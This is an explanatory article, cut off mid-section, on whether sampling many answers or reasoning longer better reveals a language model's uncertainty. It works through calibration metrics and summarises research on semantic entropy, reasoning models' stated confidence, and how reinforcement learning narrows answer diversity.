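# Sampling Many Answers or Reasoning Longer: Which Better Shows When a Language Model Is Unsure

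## What are the two methods, and what counts as a good signal of doubt?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. A false answer can be as fluent as a true one, so anyone who relies on the answers needs some other sign of which ones to doubt.

Two ways of using extra computation can provide signs that a model is unsure. *Parallel sampling* means asking the model the same question several times, independently and with some randomness, and comparing the answers. *Long reasoning* means letting the model write a long chain of intermediate steps, the *reasoning trace*, before it gives one answer. Researchers developed both mainly to get more answers right, and judging what they reveal about doubt requires a separate standard for what counts as a good signal.

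### One question asked both ways

Suppose a user asks a model, "How many days after 17 March is 5 June?" The correct answer is 80. With parallel sampling, the user asks the question in ten new conversations and tells the model to reply with only a number. Seven replies are 80, two are 79 and one is 81. The user takes 80 as the answer, and the three different replies suggest that the question is not trivial for this model.

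With long reasoning, the model receives the question once. In its trace, it counts 14 days left in March, adds 30 for April, 31 for May and 5 for June, rechecks whether to count the starting day, and ends at 80. There is no second answer to compare, but the trace shows which part of the problem was difficult, and the user can ask the model how sure it is.

Ten samples can differ only if the choice of tokens involves chance, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much. The model first computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each possible next token. It then divides every logit by the temperature T and converts the results into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where zᵢ is the logit of token i. A glossary entry in *GenAI and GraphRAG*, a course from the database company Neo4j, gives an example with three candidate words. The word "spaceman" has a probability of 86.7% at T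 = 0.5, 66.5% at T = 1 and 50.6% at T = 2, but the words' ranking by probability is the same at every temperature.

Lowering the temperature therefore makes ten samples agree more, even though the model's knowledge has not changed. An agreement figure means little without the temperature that produced it, and users cannot always choose that temperature. According to the programming site Real Python, Anthropic's interface rejects any value other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6. An overseer of those models can still draw samples but cannot use temperature to adjust how much they vary.

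The standard way to turn many samples into one answer is a majority vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) named this method *self-consistency* in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They showed models a few worked examples so that each sample included short reasoning before its answer, drew 40 samples per question, and kept the most common answer regardless of the reasoning behind it. They hypothesized that different correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer more often than mistaken ones do. With Google's PaLM-540B, accuracy on a set of grade-school mathematics problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The vote works directly when answers come from a fixed set, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Wang and colleagues note that free text first requires a way to tell whether two answers agree.

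### Controlling how long a model reasons

The *reasoning budget* is the number of tokens a model may or must use for reasoning before it answers. Commercial providers mostly offer it as an "effort" setting. OpenAI's developer documentation lists values from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts all of them. It says a model may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Anthropic offers five levels, and its *Effort* page describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The companion page, *Steering thinking*, adds that the model determines for each request whether to reason at all, and that no level guarantees a reasoning trace. Two questions sent at the same setting can therefore receive very different amounts of reasoning.

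A cap on output tokens strictly limits what the user spends, but it is a poor way to control how deeply a model reasons, because it covers the reasoning and the answer together. OpenAI warns that a response can hit the cap before any visible text appears, in which case the user pays for the reasoning and gets no answer.

Researchers who run a model on their own machines can control the length of its reasoning directly. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced *budget forcing* in *s1*. A reasoning model ends its trace with a special marker. To shorten the trace, the software inserts that marker once the model reaches a limit, which forces the model to give its current best answer. To lengthen it, the software blocks the marker and appends the word "Wait", so the model continues. In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop, but after "Wait" it recounts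 and finds three. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) uses two versions, one in which the experimenters vary how many times they append "Wait" and another in which they keep appending it until the trace reaches an exact number of tokens.

Forcing a model to reason longer has improved accuracy modestly. Muennighoff and colleagues raised their model's accuracy on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems. The gains flattened after six extensions, and blocking the marker that ends its reasoning too often sent the model into repetitive loops.

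In a follow-up analysis, *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Wu (2025) separated the effects of shortening and lengthening the reasoning. Accuracy rose smoothly with length largely because tight limits forced premature answers, and accuracy recovered as the limits loosened. Appending "Wait" to lengthen the reasoning usually changed nothing. One model trained on the traces of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, repeated its previous answer about 98% of the time. When answers did change, they could get worse. In one example, a model first called 9.11 larger than 9.8, corrected itself after one "Wait", and returned to the error after another.

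That kind of flipping resembles disagreement among samples, except that the attempts are not independent, because after "Wait" the model continues from text that already contains its earlier answer. An answer the model keeps after "Wait" is therefore weaker evidence than the same answer reached again from a fresh start.

The two methods can also be combined. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) did this with three open reasoning models in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. Each sample was a complete reasoning trace followed by an answer, with room for up to 60,000 tokens. If a typical trace takes 5,000 tokens, ten samples use 50,000, while ten bare numbers would use a few dozen. How much each further sample adds is also hard to know in advance. Del and colleagues observe that a model may already have considered and discarded several candidate answers within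 a long trace, so one sample may contain some of the variety that would otherwise take many. Wu describes other combinations, including schemes that run several chains of revision in parallel and pick the best result.

### Three signals of doubt

*Agreement* is the share of samples that give the most common answer, which was 70% in the example of the dates. Measuring it only requires asking the model the same question repeatedly, but every sample costs money, and the figure is coarse when there are few samples. With two, for example, it can only be 50% or 100%.

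*Stated confidence* is the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, had models choose among ten levels, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). This method takes little compute because it needs only one answer, but models tend to express high certainty even when they are wrong.

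*Token probability* is the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer as it wrote them. For text of several tokens, researchers often average the logarithms of the probabilities and convert the average back to a probability, so that long answers do not score low just because of their length. Providers can withhold these probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message saying that reasoning models do not support them.

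### Scoring a signal

A signal of doubt can be good in two ways. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy. For example, 70% of the answers given 70% confidence should be right. *Discrimination* is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever numbers it uses. The table below lists ten invented answers, six right and four wrong. The last column shows an alternative signal that gives every answer the same value.

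| Answer | Confidence | Outcome | Flat confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right | 60% |
| 2 | 90% | right | 60% |
| 3 | 90% | right | 60% |
| 4 | 90% | wrong | 60% |
| 5 | 70% | right | 60% |
| 6 | 70% | right | 60% |
| 7 | 70% | wrong | 60% |
| 8 | 70% | wrong | 60% |
| 9 | 40% | right | 60% |
| 10 | 40% | wrong | 60% |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures calibration. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The four answers at 90% have an accuracy of 75%, a gap of 0.15. The four at 70% have an accuracy of 50%, a gap of 0.20. The two at 40% also have an accuracy of 50%, a gap of 0.10. The model was underconfident in this last group, but ECE ignores the direction of the gap. The total is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.16, where zero would be perfect. The result depends on the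 grouping. If the 70% and 40% answers are pooled, their gaps partly cancel and ECE drops to 0.12.

*AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs:

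- Each right answer at 90% ties with one wrong answer and beats three, for 3.5 points. Three such answers make 10.5.
- Each right answer at 70% loses to one wrong answer, ties with two and beats one, for 2 points. Two such answers make 4.
- The right answer at 40% ties with one wrong answer and loses to the rest, for 0.5.

The sum is 15, and 15/24 gives an AUROC of 0.625.

The *Brier score* reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. The average over the ten answers is 0.252.

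In the flat column, the model is right six times in ten and gives every answer 60%, so its ECE is zero. All 24 pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.240, slightly better than the varying signal's. But the flat signal doesn't help an overseer decide which answers to check. An overseer with time to check six answers could use the varying signal to skip the four at 90%, and would catch three of the four errors. With the flat signal, the overseer would have to pick six at random and would catch 2.4 errors on average.

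The opposite failure, a wrong scale with the order intact, is easier to repair. Halving every confidence in the second column raises ECE from 0.16 to 0.24 but leaves AUROC at 0.625, because the order stays the same. Someone with a record of past answers can correct the scale, for instance by reading this model's "90%" as 75%, but no correction that keeps the order can improve the ranking. Del and colleagues chose AUROC because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement changes in steps, so comparing the two by ECE would partly compare their scales.

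AUROC can also make a signal look better than it is. Yoon and colleagues found that on multiple-choice tests, some models used little more than two levels of confidence, about 95% when the answer they had worked out was among the options and 85% when it was not. Whether the answer was listed is a clue that comes from the test's format, and using it raised the models' AUROC.

A model can also use a signal of doubt to decide whether to answer. *Abstention* means declining to answer because of doubt, and the *hallucination rate* is the share of all questions, including declined ones, that the model answers wrongly. In the table, the rate is 40% when the model answers every question. If the model declines whenever its confidence is below 50%, the rate falls to 30%, but it gives one fewer right answer. If it declines below 80%, the rate falls to 10%, but it gives only three of the six right answers.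 A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero, so the rate is meaningful only alongside the number of right answers.

### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

Accuracy measures how often a model's answers are correct, and calibration measures how closely its confidence matches how often it is correct. *Honesty* here means how closely what a model reports matches what its own internal state supports.

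Suppose a model answers 79 to the question about dates in all ten samples, assigns that answer a high token probability and states 95% confidence. It is wrong and overconfident, but its stated confidence is consistent with the rest of its observable behavior. Now suppose the ten samples scatter over five different numbers, all given with 95% confidence. The model's own distribution over answers then supports far less confidence than it reports. Its stated confidence may have no connection to the spread of its answers, so the mismatch need not involve any intent to mislead. An overseer still needs different remedies for the two cases. Doubt has to come from outside in the first case, from a document or another checker, while in the second the overseer needs a way to get at doubt that already exists in the model.

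A signal can be well calibrated without being honest. The flat signal in the table is perfectly calibrated, but if the model has internal information that separates answer 1 from answer 10, reporting 60% for both leaves that information out. An answer key is enough to measure accuracy and calibration, but measuring honesty requires a second reading of the model's state, from repeated samples, token probabilities or the network's internal activations. Each of these is an imperfect guide to what the model has represented.

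## When does agreement among sampled answers track the truth?

Agreement among sampled answers shows how likely a model is to repeat an answer. It is evidence that the answer is correct only if the model's answers vary more on questions it gets wrong. For some models and questions, the relationship is close enough that 70% agreement means roughly a 70% chance of being right. The training that turns a raw language model into a product often weakens this relationship, and models sometimes give the same wrong answer every time.

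### Measuring how far answers spread

Suppose a model answers a question n times. Let pⱼ be the share of samples that give answer j, with answers numbered from most to least common. The *agreement rate* is p₁, and the *gap* between the two most common answers is p₁ − p₂. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adopts the gap measure from earlier work. The *entropy* of the answers, measured in nats, is H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ. It is zero when all samples agree and reaches its maximum, ln n, when every sample gives a different answer.

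If ten samples split 6, 3 and 1 among three answers, the agreement rate is 0.6 and the gap between the two most common answers is 0.3. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

A second set of ten samples would split somewhat differently. The standard error of the agreement rate is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/10), or about 0.15, so the rate over a very large number of samples might well be 45% or 75% instead of 60%. Halving that error requires four times as many samples.

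The gap between the top two answers is noisier, because a vote for one is a vote the other did not get. Its standard error is √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n), here 0.28, which is almost as large as the gap. Li and colleagues treat the two counts as independent, which gives 0.21 and understates the uncertainty in the lead. Even if the model were equally likely to give either answer, nine samples shared between them would split 6 to 3 or wider about half the time.

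Small samples also overstate agreement. A model that gives two answers equally often has a true agreement rate of 50%, but the leading answer makes up 62% of ten samples on average, because whichever answer happens to appear more often counts as the leader.

The agreement rate doesn't show how the remaining votes were split among the other answers. The table compares the ten samples above with two invented sets of 100 samples that have the same agreement rate.

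| Samples | Agreement | Gap | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, split 6, 3 and 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 100, split 50, 49 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 100, with 50 alike and 50 all different | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2.65 |

In the 50/49 split, two answers are nearly tied, so a second run could easily reverse the vote. In the scattered set, no other answer comes close to the leading one. The scattered set therefore looks safer when measured by the gap between the top two answers, but much less safe when measured by entropy. Which measure is better depends on the task. Mistakes in mathematics can produce many different wrong answers, so an answer with a clear lead is often correct even when the rest are scattered. When a question asks for a person's name, 50 different names suggest that the model is guessing. An overseer who keeps the full list of answers can check both measures.

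Temperature can greatly affect these figures. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a test in which agreement fell from 66% to 30% as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2.0, while accuracy stayed near 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6.

### From counting votes to comparing meanings

Wang and colleagues took a vote among sampled answers to pick a better one. Later researchers treated disagreement among the samples as a warning that the model might be wrong, and extended the approach to free text. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul and colleagues, 2023) samples several responses and looks for sentences that the other responses contradict. Also in 2023, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced *semantic entropy*, the entropy of sampled answers after grouping those with the same meaning. Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect hallucinations in a 2024 paper in *Nature*.

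To compute semantic entropy (SE), software samples several answers and uses a second model to judge whether one sentence implies another. It groups answers that mean the same, adds up the probabilities in each group, and takes the entropy of the totals: SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the total for group c. In an example from *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025), "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" belong in the same group. If four of ten responses are "Paris", three are "It's Paris" and three are "Paris, I think", their entropy as plain strings is 1.09 nats, but their semantic entropy, computed from each group's share of the responses, is zero. Using shares instead of probabilities also lets the method work when a provider hides token probabilities.

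The method targets *confabulations*, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Farquhar and colleagues showed the method detects this subset of hallucinations and works on new questions. It also describes a 2024 successor that needs less computation, in which Kossen and colleagues trained probes to supply the signal. The probes read the network's internal activations, so only an overseer with access to the network can use them.

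Semantic entropy has held up reasonably well, though its advantage over simpler methods is small. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 16 methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and four open-weight models. Its main score, the prediction rejection ratio, measures how well a method identifies answers to discard, from 0 for discarding at random to 1 for discarding the wrong answers first. On clear questions with one right answer, semantic entropy averaged 0.589, compared with 0.580 for the probability of a single response, which needs no repeated sampling, and 0.611 for a two-step request for stated confidence. When the test also included ambiguous questions and questions with several valid answers, semantic entropy fell to 0.425, within 0.001 of the best method, while response probability fell to 0.415 and stated confidence to 0.319.

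### Why sampled answers can be calibrated at all

None of these formulas guarantees that answers with 70% agreement are correct 70% of the time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for why agreement and accuracy often match in *base models*, which have learned only to predict the next token of existing text. They measure confidence by the agreement rate after grouping.

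Training penalizes a base model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that followed. Suppose that on some set of questions, a model puts 70% on its leading answer but is right only 60% of the time. Its average penalty for this split between the leading answer and everything else is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696. A simple rule of lowering the leading answer to 60% whenever it has 70% would reduce the penalty to 0.673. Training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty, so a well-trained base model should have few simple improvements like this left.

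Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over groups of answers if and only if no rule of this kind would lower its loss. They assume that training finds every rule that is easy to learn, and they prove weaker versions of this claim.

A language model writes one token at a time, which affects how easily it can learn a rule. To make every wording of "Paris" less likely, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token, before it has written any answer. It can do so only if it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, whether or not those answers are correct. This is possible for a question about the capital of France, but usually not for a hard mathematics problem solved step by step, because the final answer depends on steps the model has yet to write.

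The argument also requires the model to have learned by minimizing this kind of loss, as it does in pretraining and *supervised fine-tuning* (further training on example responses) but not in reinforcement learning. The questions must resemble the training data too, which is why Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common human misconceptions.

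They tested the predictions in more than 650 experiments with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, drawing 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. They used two sets of mathematics questions and two of factual questions. Nearly all base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated, and the small ones did as well as the large ones. The team also trained a small add-on to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Where the add-on learned this easily, the model tended to be better calibrated, as the theory predicts.

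Models tuned to follow instructions did worse, and many were overconfident. In one comparison of three versions of the same seven-billion-parameter model, the base version and a version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a third, which had also been trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Training on these pairs does not use the loss on which the argument depends.

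Short chain-of-thought reasoning also worsened calibration on mathematics, but there it made base models underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even when only a small share of the samples agreed on it. Tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on those easy problems and overconfident on harder ones.

Most people use models that are tuned, and many of these reason before answering, so the theory guarantees nothing about them. Because the results on easy and hard mathematics were mixed, no single correction would make agreement match accuracy. An overseer would need a record of answers to similar questions to know how often an answer with 60% agreement is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration, not discrimination, so agreement may still be useful for ranking answers by how likely they are to be correct, even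 where the percentages are wrong.

### Errors that every sample shares

Extra samples reduce only part of the error in an agreement rate. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference, separate the parts. Let p be the probability that the model gives a certain answer, and let c be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected squared difference between the answer's share of n samples and c is

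p(1 − p)/n + (p − c)².

The first term, *estimation error*, shrinks as n grows, while the second, *model error*, does not depend on n. If a model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time, ten samples have an expected error of 0.009 + 0.81. With 1,000 samples, the first term falls to 0.00009 and the total is still about 0.81. Weighting the vote by token probabilities does not change the second term, but Zhou and colleagues show that it makes the first shrink faster. Their full method needed at most half as many samples for the same accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

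Semantic entropy is zero whenever a model gives the same answer every time, whether or not that answer is correct. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that all ten samples were identical in about 12% of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's hallucinations on a reading-comprehension set. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. These figures are compatible, because unanimous errors can be a small share of all errors and still a large share of unanimous answers. The second figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to trust a unanimous answer.

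*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents hallucinations with high token probability and low semantic entropy even when the model had the correct knowledge, so missing knowledge is not the only cause of confident errors.

The largest of these audits, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), analyzed 265,000 samples that 53 graduate students collected from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the full GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level in 62% of cases, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Despite its higher agreement, the full model was no more accurate overall, at 48% against 52% for mini. On 28% of the questions, every student who tested GPT-4.1 found at least 80% agreement on a wrong answer.

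The students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison with fixed versions on 48 questions. The larger model's answers again agreed with each other more, but both models were right 48% of the time. Letting GPT-4.1 mini reason step by step cut the error rate among high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%, although the evidence that agreement then ranked answers better was borderline.

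Low agreement is therefore a good reason to check an answer, but high agreement is only a weak reason to skip the check. If a question has one right answer and the samples are grouped correctly, the share of correct samples cannot exceed the agreement rate. With 40% agreement, at least 60% of the samples are wrong. With 100% agreement, the samples are either all correct or all wrong, and there is no way to tell which from the samples alone.

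Asking a model from another company helps less than one might hope. In an exploratory test with three of Anthropic's Claude models, Ding found that GPT and Claude models picked the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, at least among the two smaller sizes. Ding also shuffled the answer options on GPQA and found that part of GPT-4.1's agreement came from their position. Shuffling is an easy precaution for multiple-choice questions, since an answer that depends on its position will then change.

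### Ambiguous questions and badly grouped answers

Sampled answers can disagree even when all of them are correct. Asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, a model can say "Royalists" in half its samples and "Parliamentarians" in the rest, and be right every time. *Why Don't You Know?* includes this question in a set of 539 triplets, each containing a version with one right answer, a version with several valid answers and a version with too little context to answer. Semantic entropy's score fell from 0.589 on the versions with one right answer to 0.429 on those with several, because it counted differences between valid answers as uncertainty.

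Unclear questions cause the opposite problem. When a question doesn't specify which war or treaty it is about, the model should ask. It may instead assume the same reading in every sample, so its answers agree. *Why Don't You Know?* found that such ambiguity lowered measured uncertainty in every family of methods it tested. On a mix of ambiguous and clear questions, semantic entropy scored 0.444.

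When an ambiguous question produces disagreement, the pattern of answers can help identify the ambiguity. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives the sampled answers to a second model, which judges whether the disagreement comes from an unclear question, missing knowledge or both. Clarifying the questions it labeled unclear greatly reduced the disagreement, but clarification made little difference where knowledge was missing. An overseer can therefore send unclear questions back to the user and use a document or a search to fill gaps in knowledge. The method does not help when every sample assumes the same interpretation of the question without stating it.

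Grouping adds errors of its own. "In the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century" can both be right, but *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) points out that semantic entropy puts them in separate groups because they differ in meaning. Five samples of each would give an agreement rate of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69 nats, although no sample contradicts another. Grouping too loosely has the reverse effect, since merging "1923" with "the 1920s" can hide a wrong year.

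The problem grows as answers get longer and more structured. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) note in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* that two programs can implement the same algorithm with different names and control flow, and two proofs can reach the same result through different lemmas. Exact text matching then splits the vote among answers that agree in substance. Agreement rates are most trustworthy for numbers, short names and multiple-choice letters. For longer answers, they also depend on how well equivalent answers are grouped.

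### How reinforcement learning narrows the answers

Developers now train most reasoning models with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each result, and training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Approaches the model already favors appear in more of the attempts, so training reinforces them more. The model then favors them even more strongly, and its outputs become less varied.

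Narrowing the range of answers is harmless, and even useful, when they converge on the truth. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) drew 32 responses per problem from models before and after this training. For ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4% as the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66 nats, equivalent to going from an even spread over 3.7 answers to one over 1.9. For a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 43.0% to 61.3% and entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61 nats. These averages cannot show whether the models also came to agree more on the problems they still got wrong.

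Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, come closest to answering that question. They drew 256 responses per problem from two small Qwen models and grouped the problems by how often the base model had solved them. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on training problems the base model had never solved and by 0.6 points on those it had solved one to four times. Entropy nevertheless fell at every level of difficulty, so on the hardest problems the responses became more alike with almost no gain in accuracy.

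Kim and colleagues trace this to the training method. When every attempt at a hard problem fails, that problem contributes nothing to the update. Easier problems in the same batch then determine how the model changes, and as a side effect the model can lose its rare correct answers to the hard one. Both models are small, so the size of the effect in current commercial models is unknown.

Other measurements of related quantities point the same way. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed a seven-billion-parameter model through 20 passes over its training problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, accuracy on two harder benchmarks barely moved, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Late training therefore removed some correct alternatives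 that an overseer could previously have found by sampling repeatedly. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that this kind of training also raised an eight-billion-parameter model's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and worsened its calibration.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, found that the variety disappears mostly in a solution's opening move. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, because a program can list every valid solution. In one training run, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of valid solutions that appeared in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. When they supplied the first number and operation of a neglected solution, the trained model completed a valid solution of that type 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without the hint.

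This experiment bears on how much agreement is worth, although it studied routes to a known target and did not measure agreement on final answers. Wang and colleagues argued for voting on the grounds that different lines of reasoning rarely reach the same wrong answer. Ten traces that open with the same step are less varied, and a mistake in that step can affect all ten. Zhou and Li recovered some of the variety by blending part of the trained network with an earlier checkpoint, which raised the share of solutions found by 37% with no loss of accuracy. This method requires access to the model's weights. An overseer without that access can at least recheck any agreement threshold whenever the provider releases a new version.

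The clearest cases of agreement without accuracy come from training that rewards agreement itself. Some methods use no answer key and treat the majority answer as correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under such a reward, the probability of the answer the model already favors converges to 1, whether or not it is right. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) observed this process in a seven-billion-parameter model trained on the 30 problems of a mathematics competition. The majority answer's share of the samples rose much faster than it did with true answers as the reward, and accuracy leveled off soon after the share reached its ceiling. Accuracy still rose from 7.5% to 22.1%, but training on the true answers to the same problems brought it to 62.7%.

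The process can also end in complete collapse. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) studies training with a majority reward on 64 multiple-choice questions and describes a state in which the model's most likely answer was the same letter for every question, with 12% accuracy.

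## Does reasoning longer make a model's stated confidence more accurate?

A model usually states more accurate confidence when it reasons before answering than when it answers directly, at least on questions it has a fair chance of getting right. When a model already reasons, making it reason longer has helped in some tests and hurt in others. Some studies that seem to contradict each other make different comparisons, one between reasoning and no reasoning and another between longer and shorter reasoning.

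Stated confidence would be most useful when every sampled answer repeats the same mistake, because agreement between the samples then makes the wrong answer look reliable. A model that considers several candidate answers within one reasoning trace might still report lower confidence in those cases.

### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

Yoon and colleagues make the main case that reasoning helps. They compared six open reasoning models, each with about 32 billion parameters, with ordinary chat models from the same families. Two of the six datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, test factual recall, and the other four contain multiple-choice questions, two on mathematics and two on other subjects. Each model worked out answers to 1,000 questions per dataset, assessed its confidence in each answer and chose one of ten labeled confidence levels. They report that the reasoning model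 did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset.

The count by Yoon and colleagues needs a small correction. Two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical figures on all six datasets, so one set of figures is probably a copy of the other. The count also omits one exception, on a mathematics dataset, where the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen had a slightly worse ECE than its ordinary counterpart (0.105 against 0.094). Dropping the duplicate and counting that exception leaves 26 of 30, which supports the same conclusion. The three exceptions that the paper acknowledges all concern AUROC on multiple-choice questions, where the answer options gave the ordinary models a clue.

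On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart, even though it answered fewer questions correctly (57% against 64%). Its ECE was lower (0.209 against 0.246) and its AUROC was higher (0.721 against 0.643). Higher accuracy can't explain the lower ECE here, as it could for a model that reports 90% confidence for everything and starts answering more questions correctly.

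### How confidence changes during a trace

To see when the improvement happens, Yoon and colleagues cut finished traces at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of their tokens. At each cut, they made the model stop reasoning and immediately give an answer and a confidence level. They used the two factual datasets because cutting traces short on those questions has little effect on accuracy.

In one trace, the model is asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. It correctly answers Cleisthenes wherever the trace is cut off, but its confidence rises when it recalls that Cleisthenes created the council, falls when it considers Pericles, and rises again once it rules Pericles out.

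Across the datasets, the reasoning models' confidence became steadily more accurate as they reasoned, with one exception in Qwen3's ECE. The ordinary models' confidence did not improve consistently over their shorter chains of reasoning, and some measures got worse. On NonambigQA, those models had their best Brier scores before they wrote any reasoning.

Yoon and colleagues then edited the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen to find out which parts mattered. They used GPT-4.1 to remove either the hedging phrases, such as "I think" and "maybe", or the exploration and backtracking, which left only the steps that supported the final answer. In a third version, they removed the passage in which the model explicitly assessed its own confidence. The model stated its confidence again from each edited trace. For all three edits, accuracy on each dataset stayed within about one percentage point of the original.

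| Trace given to the model | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without assessing its confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without exploration and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

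Removing exploration and backtracking from the reasoning trace increased expected calibration error (ECE) the most. On TriviaQA, it left the model slightly worse calibrated than having no trace. Removing explicit reasoning about confidence had a much smaller effect, so the model's stated confidence seems to depend mostly on its work on the question itself.

Removing the hedging phrases made the model overconfident but better at ranking its answers, because on TriviaQA it then used almost only two confidence levels, 95% for answers that were mostly right and 65% for answers that were mostly wrong. In an edited trace that Yoon and colleagues print, cutting the exploration also removed the hedges, which could explain part of the rise in ECE. It cannot easily explain the fall in AUROC, since removing hedges alone raised AUROC. Exploration therefore does seem to help a model tell its right answers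 from its wrong ones, though the model was judging text that GPT-4.1 had rewritten.

In a third experiment, Yoon and colleagues showed three ordinary models three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and had them reason in the same style. All three improved on every measure of confidence on both factual datasets. The largest gain was GLM-4's on NonambigQA, where ECE fell from 0.338 to 0.126 and AUROC rose from 0.573 to 0.715. Each model's weights were the same with and without the examples, so differences in training cannot explain the gains. A user with an ordinary model can try this by changing only the prompt, though the responses will be longer.

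### Harder questions and bare numbers

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, compared three kinds of model: ordinary chat models, models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning traces, and models given further reinforcement learning. On 60 problems from a mathematics competition, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.752 for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B, 0.240 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and 0.183 for Skywork-32B, which had the further reinforcement learning.

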